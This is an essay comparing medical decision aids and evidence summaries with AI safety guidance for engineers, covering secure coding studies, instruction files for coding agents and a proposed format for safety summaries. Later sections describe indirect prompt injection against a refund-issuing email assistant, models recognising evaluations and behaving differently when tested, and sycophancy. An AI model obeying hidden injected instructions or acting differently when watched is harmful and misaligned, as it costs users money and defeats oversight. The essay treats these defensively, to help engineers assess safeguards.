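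The last two rows are less precise than they look. They are averages, and a patient's chance of diabetes depends on how likely she was to get it anyway. Most of the diabetes studies lasted four or five years, so the diabetes figure covers a different period from the benefit figure. Using the same period for every outcome is another of the optional IPDAS criteria.

A patient in Canada might read HealthLink BC's *Statins*, in which a statin lowers the number of people who have a heart attack or stroke from 10 in 100 to 8, half the benefit that NICE gives. NICE also counts angina and assumes a high-intensity dose, which may explain the gap, but patients are unlikely to notice these differences. HealthLink BC also says it is unclear whether statins cause muscle aches, while NICE estimates that they do in 2 people in 100.

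The starting risk matters as much as the relative effect. The paper version of Statin Choice came in only three forms, for risks of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and *The impact of decision aids to enhance shared decision making for diabetes* assigns the 50 per cent sheet to everyone above 30 per cent. With NICE's relative effect, that sheet would show 18 people in 100 benefiting, but the right number for a patient whose risk is 31 per cent is 11. The electronic version at the Mayo Clinic avoids this problem by taking each patient's data from her record, as *Exploring differences in the use of the statin choice decision aid* describes.

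### What 209 trials found

The main evidence on decision aids in general is Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a review that Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated in January 2024. It pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 adults, who faced 71 decisions. The percentages in the table come from *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients en pratique* (Henrard, 2024), a Belgian family doctor's independent appraisal of the review.

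| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score, out of 100 | 58.6 | 70.3 | High |
| Judged the chances accurately | 28.1% | 53.2% | High |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 25.7% | 18.8% | High |
| Made an informed choice that fitted their values | 29.5% | 48.1% | Moderate |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed (100-point scale) | – | 10.0 points lower | High |
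| Decisional conflict: unclear about own values (100-point scale) | – | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Regret about the decision (100-point scale) | – | No significant difference | High |
| Length of visit, aid used beforehand | – | No significant difference | Not stated |
| Length of visit, aid used during it | – | 1.5 minutes longer | Not stated |

The gain in knowledge is roughly one more right answer on a ten-question test. The improvement in judging the chances is more impressive, though nearly half of aid users still got them wrong. "Usual care" is also a weak comparison, since it could mean general information, a leaflet on another subject or nothing. A hospital that already gives patients a good leaflet should expect a smaller improvement.

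The most important result is whether people chose what suited them, but it is also the least certain of the rated results. Only 21 of the 209 trials reported it, so the reviewers lowered their certainty rating in case the missing results were less favourable. Thirteen trials used a scale that counts a choice as suiting the person only if they also know enough about the options. Better knowledge can therefore raise the score even if nobody changes their mind. Henrard concludes that fewer than a third of patients under usual care choose in line with their values, but some of the others may have chosen what suited them without knowing enough to be counted.

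Decision aids led fewer people to choose major elective surgery, fewer to have prostate cancer screening, and more to have bowel cancer screening. Their effect on other decisions varied or was absent. This pattern looks sensible, because prostate screening finds many cancers that would never have caused harm. But a biased aid would also shift choices, so the shift alone isn't evidence that people chose better.

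The evidence on what happens after the decision is poor. Twenty of the 25 trials that examined whether people kept to their chosen option found no effect, and the other five found an improvement. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, points out that none of the trials measured the health outcomes that people's preferences were about, such as whether a patient who chose surgery so she could walk without pain was later able to.

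Statin Choice shows how these results can differ from trial to trial. In its first trial, with 98 patients at a specialist clinic, the aid improved patients' understanding of their risk, and more of them were taking their statins as prescribed three months later. The later trial in *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes*, set in primary care, found no difference in cholesterol or in how regularly patients took their medicines. But that trial had prescription results for only 16 statin users, and all 16 collected their tablets, so no aid could have improved that result.

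### Before the visit or during it?

Patients can read a long aid such as NICE's at home, at their own speed and with their family. Encounter aids are shorter because doctor and patient use them together. Examples include Statin Choice and the Option Grid, which Glyn Elwyn and colleagues developed. An Option Grid is a one-page table with the treatments across the top and patients' common questions down the side. A patient can read across the row on recovery time, for example, and ignore the rest.

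Few data show which type works better. The Cochrane reviewers excluded trials that compared one aid with another, so their averages can't show this. An earlier version of the review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, noted that little was known about how much detail an aid needs to have an effect. The first Statin Choice trial tested timing by randomly assigning patients to go through the aid with their doctor during the visit or with a researcher beforehand, according to *Genders of patients and clinicians and their effect on shared decision making*. But the trial divided only 98 patients among four groups, so it could have detected only a large difference.

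Decision aids used during the visit made it 1.5 minutes longer, in eight trials with 2,702 people. Henrard suggests that doctors may simply have needed practice. Long aids, which are used before the visit, did not clearly lengthen it, but this estimate is less certain. It comes from five trials with 420 people, and its confidence interval runs from about eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer, so it is only weak evidence in favour of long aids.

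A long aid also doesn't help a patient who doesn't read it, or who reads it but doesn't speak up when the doctor has already decided. Montori's team designed their page to avoid these problems. The encounter aid seems the better choice for a decision like starting a statin, which can be made in one visit and changed later. A patient considering surgery usually has weeks to decide and can't undo the operation, so the case for a long aid at home followed by a short one in the clinic is stronger.

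### Keeping the numbers current

A decision aid can go out of date even without a new trial of the treatment. EBSCO notes that the equations American doctors previously used to estimate cardiovascular risk are known to overestimate it in today's patients. The 2026 guideline replaces them with newer equations called PREVENT. An aid that still uses the old equations will overstate the benefit of a statin in the same proportion, even if its trial evidence is good.

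Updating an aid by hand takes a lot of work. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* describes a second edition that its developers had nearly finished when the new IPDAS criteria came out in March 2025, so they had to check it again and make further edits. A guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, and few panels could do this much work for each one.

One answer is to generate aids from tables that the panel has already made. Guideline panels use the online platform MAGICapp to write and publish their recommendations with the GRADE evidence behind them. In the SHARE-IT project, which Agoritsas and colleagues described in the BMJ in 2015, researchers designed encounter aids that software builds from those tables. The doctor and patient first see a list of outcomes and pick the ones the patient cares about. For each, the screen then shows how many people in 1,000 would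 have that outcome with each option, and how certain the evidence is.

For a child's ear infection, a parent who picked pain and side effects would see only the figures for those two outcomes, in the same form as Käypä hoito's table. If the panel updates the table after a new trial, the aid changes too. The aid also shows the certainty of evidence for each outcome, which is optional under IPDAS.

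The aid costs less to produce because the panel's work serves two purposes, but the panel's mistakes also carry over. If the table has only an average starting risk, both of our statin patients will see the same benefit. The aid will also omit any outcome the panel left out, such as how many days of work a parent will miss. Developers can test the general design with patients once, but they are unlikely to test each aid the software produces, so a confusing outcome label could reach many clinics before anyone notices. These risks seem acceptable if the alternative is an aid that nobody updates, or no aid at all.

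### Why so few patients see one

Decision aids have official support, but getting clinics to use them remains a challenge. More than 90 clinical guidelines refer to the Cochrane review, according to Cochrane's *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Stacey and Volk, citing a 2019 survey of the trials' authors, report that few aids had been used in practice after their trials ended. They also cite "Many miles to go", a 2013 review by Elwyn and colleagues of attempts to introduce aids into routine care. *Wilfully out of sight?* reviews the same problem for cancer.

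Statin Choice had advantages that most aids lack, including several trials, a free website and a place in the Mayo Clinic's patient records. The website had more than 166,000 hits in 2016. But *Developing a toolkit to implement the Statin Choice Conversation Aid at scale* found limited evidence that organisations had adopted the aid, even at Mayo, and only Mayo's clinicians could use it from within the patient record. To address this, the paper presents a toolkit designed to reduce the work of introducing the aid.

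Decision aids add little time to a single visit, but the time adds up over a day. Advocates usually answer doctors' worries about time with the Cochrane results, and Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that aids don't substantially lengthen consultations. An extra 1.5 minutes is still 15 per cent of a ten-minute appointment, and a doctor who used an aid with eight patients a day would finish 12 minutes later. The trials also measured only the visit itself, not the time someone spends finding the right aid, printing or sending it, and checking that it is current.

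Finding the aid may be the bigger obstacle. Like a Cochrane review, an aid covers only one decision, so a doctor may doubt that a suitable one exists. Henrard reports that the great majority of the tools in the trials aren't available in Belgium. Belgian doctors can open simplified guideline summaries for patients in the medical record, but these don't focus on a choice. Putting aids in the record, or in the point-of-care summaries that doctors already open, would make them easier to find than putting them on another website.

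Some doctors also have a reason not to offer a choice. If a health system judges a clinic by how many patients reach a cholesterol target, a patient who makes an informed decision to refuse a statin makes the clinic look worse. Montori's team criticised such targets in 2007 because the evidence for them was weak. An aid can't remove that incentive, but a health system could stop counting informed refusals as failures.

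Doctors might also reasonably ask why they should spend time on a tool that hasn't improved anyone's health in a trial. Advocates reply that patients have a right to understand and take part in decisions about their own bodies, even if doing so doesn't improve their health, and that doctors in Belgium have a legal duty to inform them. This argument is convincing when the options are medically about equal, since there may be no health gain to find. It is a weaker reason to choose a decision aid over a good leaflet and an unhurried conversation, which might meet the same duty.

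To encourage doctors to use decision aids, Washington State gives them stronger legal protection if they use a certified one. Since 2016 it has certified aids that meet criteria based on IPDAS. Fowler, Barry and colleagues would go further and require patients to review a high-quality aid before important tests and treatments. A requirement would get more aids to patients, but a hospital could comply by adding the aid to the forms a patient signs on the morning of surgery, when she has already made up her mind.

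## Where do engineers look for guidance when a release is due?

Engineers mostly look for safety guidance where they look for help with any other programming problem. Ten years ago that meant a search engine and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Now it often means an AI coding assistant. People who build AI products also use published guidelines, often to teach or persuade colleagues, but the guidelines haven't removed the pressure to ship on time.

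Suppose an engineer is finishing a phone app for release on Friday. The app has to send data to the company's server over an encrypted connection, but the connection fails because the certificate that proves the server's identity has the wrong name on it. She could ask for a correct certificate, write code that makes an exception for this one, or make the app accept any certificate. All three get rid of the error, but the third lets an attacker who intercepts the connection pose as the server and read what users send.

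Nobody has told her which of these is acceptable. The specification probably requires only that the app connect, and it will do so in every test her team runs, whichever she chooses. Security is one requirement alongside speed, cost and appearance, and it is easy to miss because an insecure app usually looks the same as a secure one.

### Working code and secure code

The certificate error comes from an experiment with Android developers. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment in a magazine article, a year after first reporting it in *You Get Where You're Looking for*. The experiment was about software security, not AI safety, but it is still useful because it measured what developers built, not just what they thought of the guidance.

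The 54 developers, 89 per cent of them students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. They had to fix the certificate error, store a user's password, open part of the app to the same developer's other apps, and add a button that dials customer support. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth group could use anything online as well as the books. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure answer to every task, and their instructions didn't mention security.

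| Source allowed | Tasks solved with working code | Working solutions that were secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) | 17 |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) | 10 |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) | 3 |
| Free choice | Just over half | 19 of 29 (66%) | 10 |

(The last column and the free-choice figure for working code are calculated from the other numbers.)

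The group using Stack Overflow and the group using the official documentation were almost the same size, and each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. On the other tasks, Stack Overflow users completed 17 insecurely, while documentation users completed only three insecurely and left most of the rest unsolved. The usual summary, that Stack Overflow gave working code and the documentation gave secure code, omits that both groups produced the same number of working, secure solutions.

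Leaving a task unsolved does no harm in a laboratory, but an engineer with a release due on Friday would keep looking. She might do what the free-choice group did. They all opened the official documentation, but as the time limit approached, they often copied code from Stack Overflow instead.

The 86 per cent may also overstate how much the documentation helped. The researchers scored security only for code that worked, and the people who got their code to work with the documentation alone may have been the better programmers. Participants with books produced the most secure solutions overall, 27, but only one person in the free-choice group used a book.

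The documentation and the books explained ideas well but had too little code, so people using them could often describe the secure solution correctly but not write it. Stack Overflow had code to copy, but often without a warning about the risks. Developers using it read 41 relevant discussions, 20 of which had code they could paste into an app. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten mentioned the risk. Some developers knew the risk anyway, including one who remarked "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code.

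The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and in 79 per cent of tasks the participants never mentioned security. Only four people searched for the words "secure" or "security". The 14 people with recent professional experience solved more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

Lookup tools in medicine have the same limitation. For this reason, Acar and colleagues doubted that a separate website of expert security answers would be enough. They preferred to add secure, working code to the official documentation and to choose the examples based on what developers ask about on forums.

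Their survey of 295 developers suggests that this could work. Developers mostly looked up encryption as they did any other problem, with a search engine or Stack Overflow. For Android's permissions, which control what an app may do on the phone, they most often used the official documentation (41 per cent, against 30 for search engines and 29 for Stack Overflow). These permissions exist only on Android, so developers could be fairly sure that Android's own site covered them, much as Norwegian doctors could with their emergency handbook. The survey is weak evidence because very few of the 50,000 addresses the researchers emailed produced a response.

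Insecure answers also spread to many apps. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) looked for code copied from the site in 1.3 million Android apps. According to *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019), 15.4 per cent of the apps contained security-related code from the site, and 97.9 per cent of those had at least one insecure piece. That is about 196,000 apps. Some may not have been open to attack, because an app can use insecure code without exposing the weakness.

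### After the coding assistant

These studies are now partly out of date, because an engineer can paste the certificate error into a coding assistant and get code written for her own app. Many users of the documentation understood the solution but couldn't write it, and the assistant removes that difficulty.

It doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is that engineers may not think about security in the first place. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them use AI assistants on security-related tasks. The assistants produced plausible-looking code with security gaps unless the engineer explicitly asked for more. The engineers' attention to security moved from writing the code to reviewing it.

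Reviewing may be the harder job, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* describes an older study in which 20 student developers had to write code to store passwords. None of them included any security unless they were prompted about it. An assistant that adds security only on request will also leave it out for developers who don't think to ask.

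*From Preventive to Reactive* also cites an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Clinicians in the Mayo Clinic trial were similarly confident in many of their wrong answers. Models have improved since that experiment, so the difference in security may well be smaller now. The 15 interviews can't show whether it is, because they were meant to describe how engineers work, not to count vulnerabilities.

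### What people do with AI guidelines

Several large technology companies have published guidance on designing AI products. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues studied Google's People + AI Guidebook, which combines chapters of advice with examples, case studies and workshop materials. They interviewed 31 people from 23 teams, 16 of them at Google. Nearly all were designers, user researchers or product managers. The researchers had hoped to include engineers and data scientists but couldn't recruit any.

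Many of the interviewees used the guidebook to teach. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 colleagues, and others turned its chapters into courses. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own internal guidance, using the guidebook as a benchmark. The guidebook was also useful in arguments. A product manager said that without shared principles, a recommendation about a feature can look like one person's opinion. A user researcher could point to the guidebook when data scientists doubted that findings from a small interview study applied more widely.

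Interviewees also applied the advice to products, especially the chapter on explanations and trust. They used the chapter on data collection and evaluation least, because most of them worked with models that others had trained. That is understandable for data collection, but skipping the advice on evaluation would be a greater loss, since a team still has to test a model it didn't train.

Many interviewees also found the guidebook's examples too general. A designer of medical imaging software wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine. Another interviewee wanted to know how other teams decide what is "good enough" to launch, which the guidebook didn't cover. Most teams discovered their problems during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive.

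Everyone interviewed had experience with the guidebook and had become an advocate for it, so the interviews can't show how many people opened it once and never went back, or never opened it. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop such guidelines.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) held a series of interviews and workshops with 48 people from 12 technology companies. Eighteen of the participants were software engineers, data scientists or machine learning engineers. The participants helped to design a checklist for finding and reducing an AI system's unfair treatment of different groups.

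They wanted several of the nine features that Cook's physicians wanted, including a fit with existing work and local procedures. They asked for checks at moments when the team already pauses, worked examples to copy, and freedom to adapt the list to their own product. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, makes the same point about fairness resources in general, which are meant to suit every product and can end up too vague to use on any.

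But participants also described problems that a checklist couldn't fix. One said "I get paid to go fast" and described competitors who release something every week. Others worried that raising concerns would hurt their careers, particularly if they were junior. Another said that when a team runs out of time, it first drops whatever isn't part of an official process. Managers judged teams by metrics that fairness work was unlikely to improve.

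Participants had seen this change for other requirements. One recalled that teams at first wouldn't delay a release over problems for disabled users, but now they do. This seems to have changed because management made accessibility a condition of release, with a checklist showing what that meant. Without management's backing, the checklist might have achieved little.

The two groups of practitioners disagreed on one point. Yildirim's interviewee wanted a standard for "good enough", but some of Madaio's participants feared that teams would game any numerical threshold, so the fairness checklist has none. Both concerns are reasonable. A team can satisfy an instruction to "scrutinize" a dataset with a five-minute conversation. A fixed number is harder to evade, but it can lead people to improve only the number. Doctors have had similar trouble with cholesterol targets.

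Madaio and colleagues collected practitioners' opinions about a checklist and about imagined situations in which a team might use it. They hadn't yet tried it on a real release, so the study recorded what practitioners expected but couldn't show whether the checklist made any product fairer.

More recent research suggests that better documents alone won't be enough. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) ("RAI" is responsible AI), researchers joined a technology organisation intending to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They found that many staff saw little connection between these tools and their own work, or resisted using them, which was a more pressing problem. The study covered one organisation and included only five formal interviews, though the researchers also sat in on meetings and talked to developers.

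*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and Selbst, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years. It found that awareness of responsible AI has grown and that companies have adopted guidelines and toolkits more widely. But practitioners still report too little training, uneven support from their organisations, and few tools that suit their daily work. Madaio's participants raised much the same problems in 2020. The reviewed studies rely largely on interviews, surveys and workshops, so they are better evidence of how practitioners work than of whether wider adoption has made AI products safer.

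### When the first reader is an agent

A coding agent may read the guidance before the engineer does. Coding agents are AI systems that read a project's files, edit them and run commands to complete a task. More than 60,000 public projects now include an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which typically describes the project, lists the commands for building and testing it, and sets out the team's conventions. If a team wants a safety rule to affect its code, this file may matter more than any page written for people.

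Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent attempted every task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by a language model. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction file, both with and without a generated one. An agent succeeded if its code passed the project's tests.

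The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 2 per cent on the other, which could also be chance. Both kinds raised the cost of the work by about a fifth.

Agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of this gap may arise because projects that mention a tool also depend on it, but agents used such tools more with a file than without one. They also ran more tests, which helps explain the extra cost. Most of the files also described the project, but these descriptions were much less useful, and agents didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

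These results are less discouraging for safety than they look, because the experiment measured only whether the code worked. A line telling the agent never to accept an unverified certificate could make an app safer without helping it pass any more tests. Gloaguen and colleagues name security as a subject for further research, and they cite earlier work in which the security of generated code changed with the wording of the request. Since assistants tend to leave security gaps unless someone asks for more secure code, an instruction file seems a sensible place to ask for it.

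The guidance would have to be a specific instruction, because the agents acted on commands and background information helped them little. A summary of the research on certificate attacks would probably help less than one line stating what the code must do. But an agent is likely to follow an outdated instruction just as readily, and the engineer may forget it is there.

Another study from 2026 found that instruction files made agents faster and cheaper to run, which seems to contradict the result on cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that the study didn't control for how the guidance reached the agent. The software can load the whole file at the start of every session, or give the agent a hint about where to look things up when it needs them. Designers of clinical decision support face the same choice between push and pull. An agent presumably can't get alert fatigue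 as a doctor does, but extra text can still make it do more work. GPT-5.2, for example, generated about 20 per cent more reasoning text when it had the developers' file.

Gloaguen and colleagues used only projects written in Python, which models handle well, and ran each agent once per task. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Instruction files might help more with an obscure programming language, or with a rule that models can't infer from the code.

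### How far is an engineer like a doctor?

The case for borrowing medicine's formats depends on how similar their readers are to engineers. The table compares the two groups on five points. The comparison is a judgement, based partly on the studies above.

| | Doctor with a patient waiting | Engineer with a release due |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Minutes | Days or weeks for the release, but often minutes for each problem within it |
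| Who decides | Usually the doctor, with the patient | Usually a team, including managers |
| Licence | Needs one, and can lose it | Usually needs none |
| Repeated cases | Many similar patients | Many similar coding problems, but few similar releases |
| Feedback | Slow, and often misleading | Immediate on whether the code works, late or absent on whether it is safe |

The comparison works best for small, recurring problems. A certificate error is rather like a sore throat in that thousands of people have to deal with one and researchers can test which solutions are safe. A short page with the right code could help nearly all of those people.

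Pooled evidence is much less useful for the release itself. Cochrane's reviewers could pool trials of antibiotics for sore throats because the cases were similar. A company releasing a new model to new users has no comparable set of past releases to learn from. Madaio and colleagues note that structural engineering also lacks the repeatable procedures of medicine and aviation. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, which Madaio and colleagues consider a better pattern for AI than a list of steps to remember.

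A doctor who finds a summary convincing can usually act on it herself, as doctors in the Buenos Aires trial often did, but an engineer convinced by a page of guidance may still have to persuade a product manager to move the release date. Equally good advice would therefore probably change fewer decisions in engineering. This explains why Yildirim's interviewees valued the guidebook as support in an argument. But hospitals have hierarchies too. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which, once surgical teams had a checklist, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

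Licensing gives doctors a personal reason to know the accepted guidance, since a doctor who ignores it may have to answer to a regulator or a court. Most engineers have no such reason unless their employer creates one, for example by requiring a safety check before release, and publishing better guidance wouldn't give them one.

The feedback that doctors and engineers get is more alike than it seems. An engineer finds out within seconds whether her code runs. Madaio's participants said their teams also tracked adoption, revenue and speed after launch, but not fairness. A doctor sees some of her patients again, but their recovery can mislead her. Most people with a sore throat are better within a week whatever she prescribes, so a doctor who always gives antibiotics will usually see them appear to work. Similarly, an app that accepts any certificate may run for years without a known attack,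 which gives the engineer who wrote it no reason to write the next one differently.

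## What would an AI safety summary for engineers need to contain?

An AI safety summary here means a short, maintained page that answers one engineering question from the evidence on AI safety. An engineer with a release due needs it to open with what to do, then give the exceptions, the size of the benefit, the drawbacks, and a test she can run on her own product. The page also needs a named editor and an expiry date. This design is an inference from the medical evidence and the studies of developers, and nobody has shown that it works.

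### One question, three documents

Suppose the engineer is building an assistant that reads an online shop's customer emails and can issue refunds. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email, and the model might obey it and send him money. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The engineer wants to know what to do about it before the release.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review for policymakers of research on general-purpose AI. Its section on technical safeguards takes up 12 pages, perhaps half an hour's reading, and includes a table of 17 kinds of safeguard, mostly with a strength and a weakness for each. For example, filters on a model's inputs and outputs are "very effective" against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A chart of prompt injection against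 models released between May 2024 and August 2025 shows that attackers succeeded less often against the newer models, but the rate was still "relatively high".

The engineer would learn to combine several safeguards, but not which one to add first to an assistant that issues refunds. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no specific policy recommendations. They state clearly that their evidence dates from before December 2025, but the table has no separate rating for certainty, so a reader must follow the citations to learn how much research supports "very effective".

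The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary profile on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in July 2024 for organisations that build or use AI. In mid-2026 this was still the version listed on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, where NIST also announced a revision of the underlying framework. A reader who searches the profile for "prompt injection" will quickly find a clear definition on page 11. The suggested actions fill about 35 pages of tables, where NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses.

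Many of these recommendations are for managers. One is that organisations should set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them before approving a release. Each organisation chooses its own thresholds, so an engineer still wouldn't know what counts as "good enough" to launch. The tables have columns for the action and its risks, but not for the size of the effect or the certainty of the evidence.

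The profile's age also matters. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. NIST limited its statement to the models of the time, but a hurried reader could miss that.

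A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model. Cards may be so long because they serve customers, researchers and regulators at once. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) gives that card's length as 150 pages. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, needed two posts to review the next card. The contents list of another Anthropic card shows prompt injection starting on page 75, so an engineer can find the results in a minute or two, but she then has to work out what they mean for her team.

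Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists prompt injection among its safety tests. The summary mostly compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On election topics, for instance, Opus 5 gave "fewer failed and borderline responses". Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as "markedly improved". An engineer can't tell from such comparisons whether the new model still fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

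The times in the table are estimates from page counts, and the other entries are judgements about this one question.

| | Bengio and colleagues | NIST's generative AI profile | Anthropic's Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Policymakers | Organisations that build or use AI | Customers, researchers and regulators |
| Answer to the email question | General: combine safeguards | A definition, then actions to sort through | Test results for one model |
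| Time | Half an hour | Minutes for the definition, an hour or more for the actions | Minutes to find the results, longer to interpret them |
| Recommendation | None, by design | Yes, mostly for the organisation | The summary reports results |
| Certainty | In words | No column for it | The summary compares with an earlier model |
| Date | Evidence to December 2025 | July 2024 | July 2026, for one model |

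These documents are like Cochrane reviews, useful mainly to whoever writes the summary. None is presented as a bedside reference, so it would be unfair to call them failures.

Some newer guidance is closer to what an engineer needs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) fits ten practices into a short overview, names its audience, and has a version number and date on each page. It covers AI agents that act outside their instructions, mainly during training and testing, so it doesn't answer the email question. According to the law firm Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST also plans security guidelines organised by use, such as "using agentic AI". An engineer would find her product more easily under that heading than under "Govern 1.3".

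### Ten fields

Each field below responds to something that helped or misled readers in medicine.

| Field | What the editor puts there | The medical finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The product, what the model can do and the worry, in words an engineer would type | Clinicians don't search when they doubt that an answer exists |
| Action | One instruction in the first line, marked strong or conditional | Summaries with a recommendation changed about one decision in three in Buenos Aires |
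| Exceptions | Products for which the advice is wrong or insufficient | Antibiotics help children under two with both ears infected more than the average child |
| Effect | Failures per 100 or 1,000, with and without the safeguard | Similar relative effects helped one sore throat patient in 6 but one child with earache in 20 |
| Certainty | A rating for each result | A single "A" on the Finnish page covered results that Cochrane rated from high to low |
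| Cost | Days of work, slower responses, legitimate requests refused | Antibiotics gave more children side effects than they relieved of earache |
| Test | A check to run on the product, and the result that should stop the release | A throat test finds the patients most likely to benefit |
| Sources | A link from each claim to the study | Physicians looked for citations when a reference was new to them |
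| Editor | Name, employer and financial interests | The 2014 audit scored products on named authors and disclosure |
| Dates | Last search, models tested, expiry | BMJ Best Practice's date stamps don't show which sentences are new |

A randomised trial supports including a recommendation, but the only support for naming an editor is that the auditors chose to score it. Naming one is still worthwhile, since engineers need someone to write to when the summary is wrong.

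The effect field needs one number that medical summaries don't, which is how many times the attacker can try. A patient takes a course of antibiotics once, but an attacker can send another email. Suppose one hidden instruction in 50 succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the risk grows like this:

- One attempt: 2 in 100
- Ten attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = about 18 in 100
- A hundred attempts: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 87 in 100

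Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from his failures and the shop may block him. Even so, a page that gave only the 2 per cent figure would badly mislead the engineer. The prompt injection chart in Bengio and colleagues shows success rates within ten attempts, so its figures aren't comparable with single-attempt rates.

The cost field also needs counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop gets 10,000 emails a day, five of them malicious. A filter that stops four of the five but also blocks 1 per cent of honest emails would turn away about 100 customers a day. The engineer might still want the filter if one attack could empty the refund account, or she might have a person approve large refunds instead. She can't choose sensibly if all she reads is that the filter is 80 per cent effective.

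The test field may be the most useful of the ten, because it replaces somebody else's average with a result from the engineer's own product. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the weakness, just as they didn't in the Android apps. The summary should therefore list the hidden instructions to try and how many must succeed before the team should delay the release.

The first six fields should fit on one screen, with the details underneath, which is the order Cook's physicians liked. The collection should have an obvious boundary, as the Norwegian emergency handbook does, so that engineers can guess what is in it. Fifty pages on products built with language models would probably attract more readers than fifty pages spread across all of AI safety.

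### Rating the certainty of AI evidence

GRADE has five reasons for lowering the certainty of evidence from trials, and each has a counterpart in tests of AI safeguards. The counterparts in the right-hand column are proposals, not part of GRADE.

| Reason | In a medical trial | In a test of an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Assessors knew who took the drug | The developer graded its own safeguard, or the model recognised the test |
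| Inconsistency | Trials disagree | The safeguard works in English but fails in Swahili |
| Indirectness | The trial patients differ from the reader's | The researchers tested an older model or another kind of product |
| Imprecision | Too few participants | Too few attacks |
| Publication bias | Disappointing trials stay unpublished | Companies keep failed safeguards private |

A good experiment on a safeguard could start at high certainty, as a randomised trial does. Researchers can run the same attacks on the same model with and without the safeguard, so the two sets of runs are better matched than any two groups of patients.

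Test results can be biased because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. It has reported only modest effects on behaviour so far, so test detection alone needn't lower a rating, but an editor should check whether the researchers looked for it.

Imprecision is easier to judge. If a team tries 100 hidden instructions and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one success. The team would need about 1,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 3 in 1,000.

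Indirectness will probably lower more ratings than any other factor, because researchers test the models available when they start, and developers may have replaced those models by the time the paper appears. Bengio and colleagues note that many current models resist most older tricks for getting past safeguards, although people keep finding new ones.

The error can be large. In a hypothetical experiment on a 2024 model, a filter cuts successful attacks from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100. If attacks on the current model succeed only 4 times in 100 without the filter, and the filter still halves them, it prevents 2 in 100 instead of 20. A statin decision aid with an outdated risk equation overstates the benefit in the same way. The filter may also no longer halve successful attacks, because those that still work on a newer model are probably the most sophisticated and may get past the filter too.

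Old results can also make a product look safer than it is. A successful attack on a 2024 assistant that only drafted replies could do little harm, but the same attack on one that issues refunds can cost money. The rating should cover what the model can do as well as how often it fails.

Evidence can be indirect even when the model is the same. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it has safety instructions, than when software called it without any instructions. An engineer who connects her product to the model without instructions shouldn't rely on results from claude.ai.

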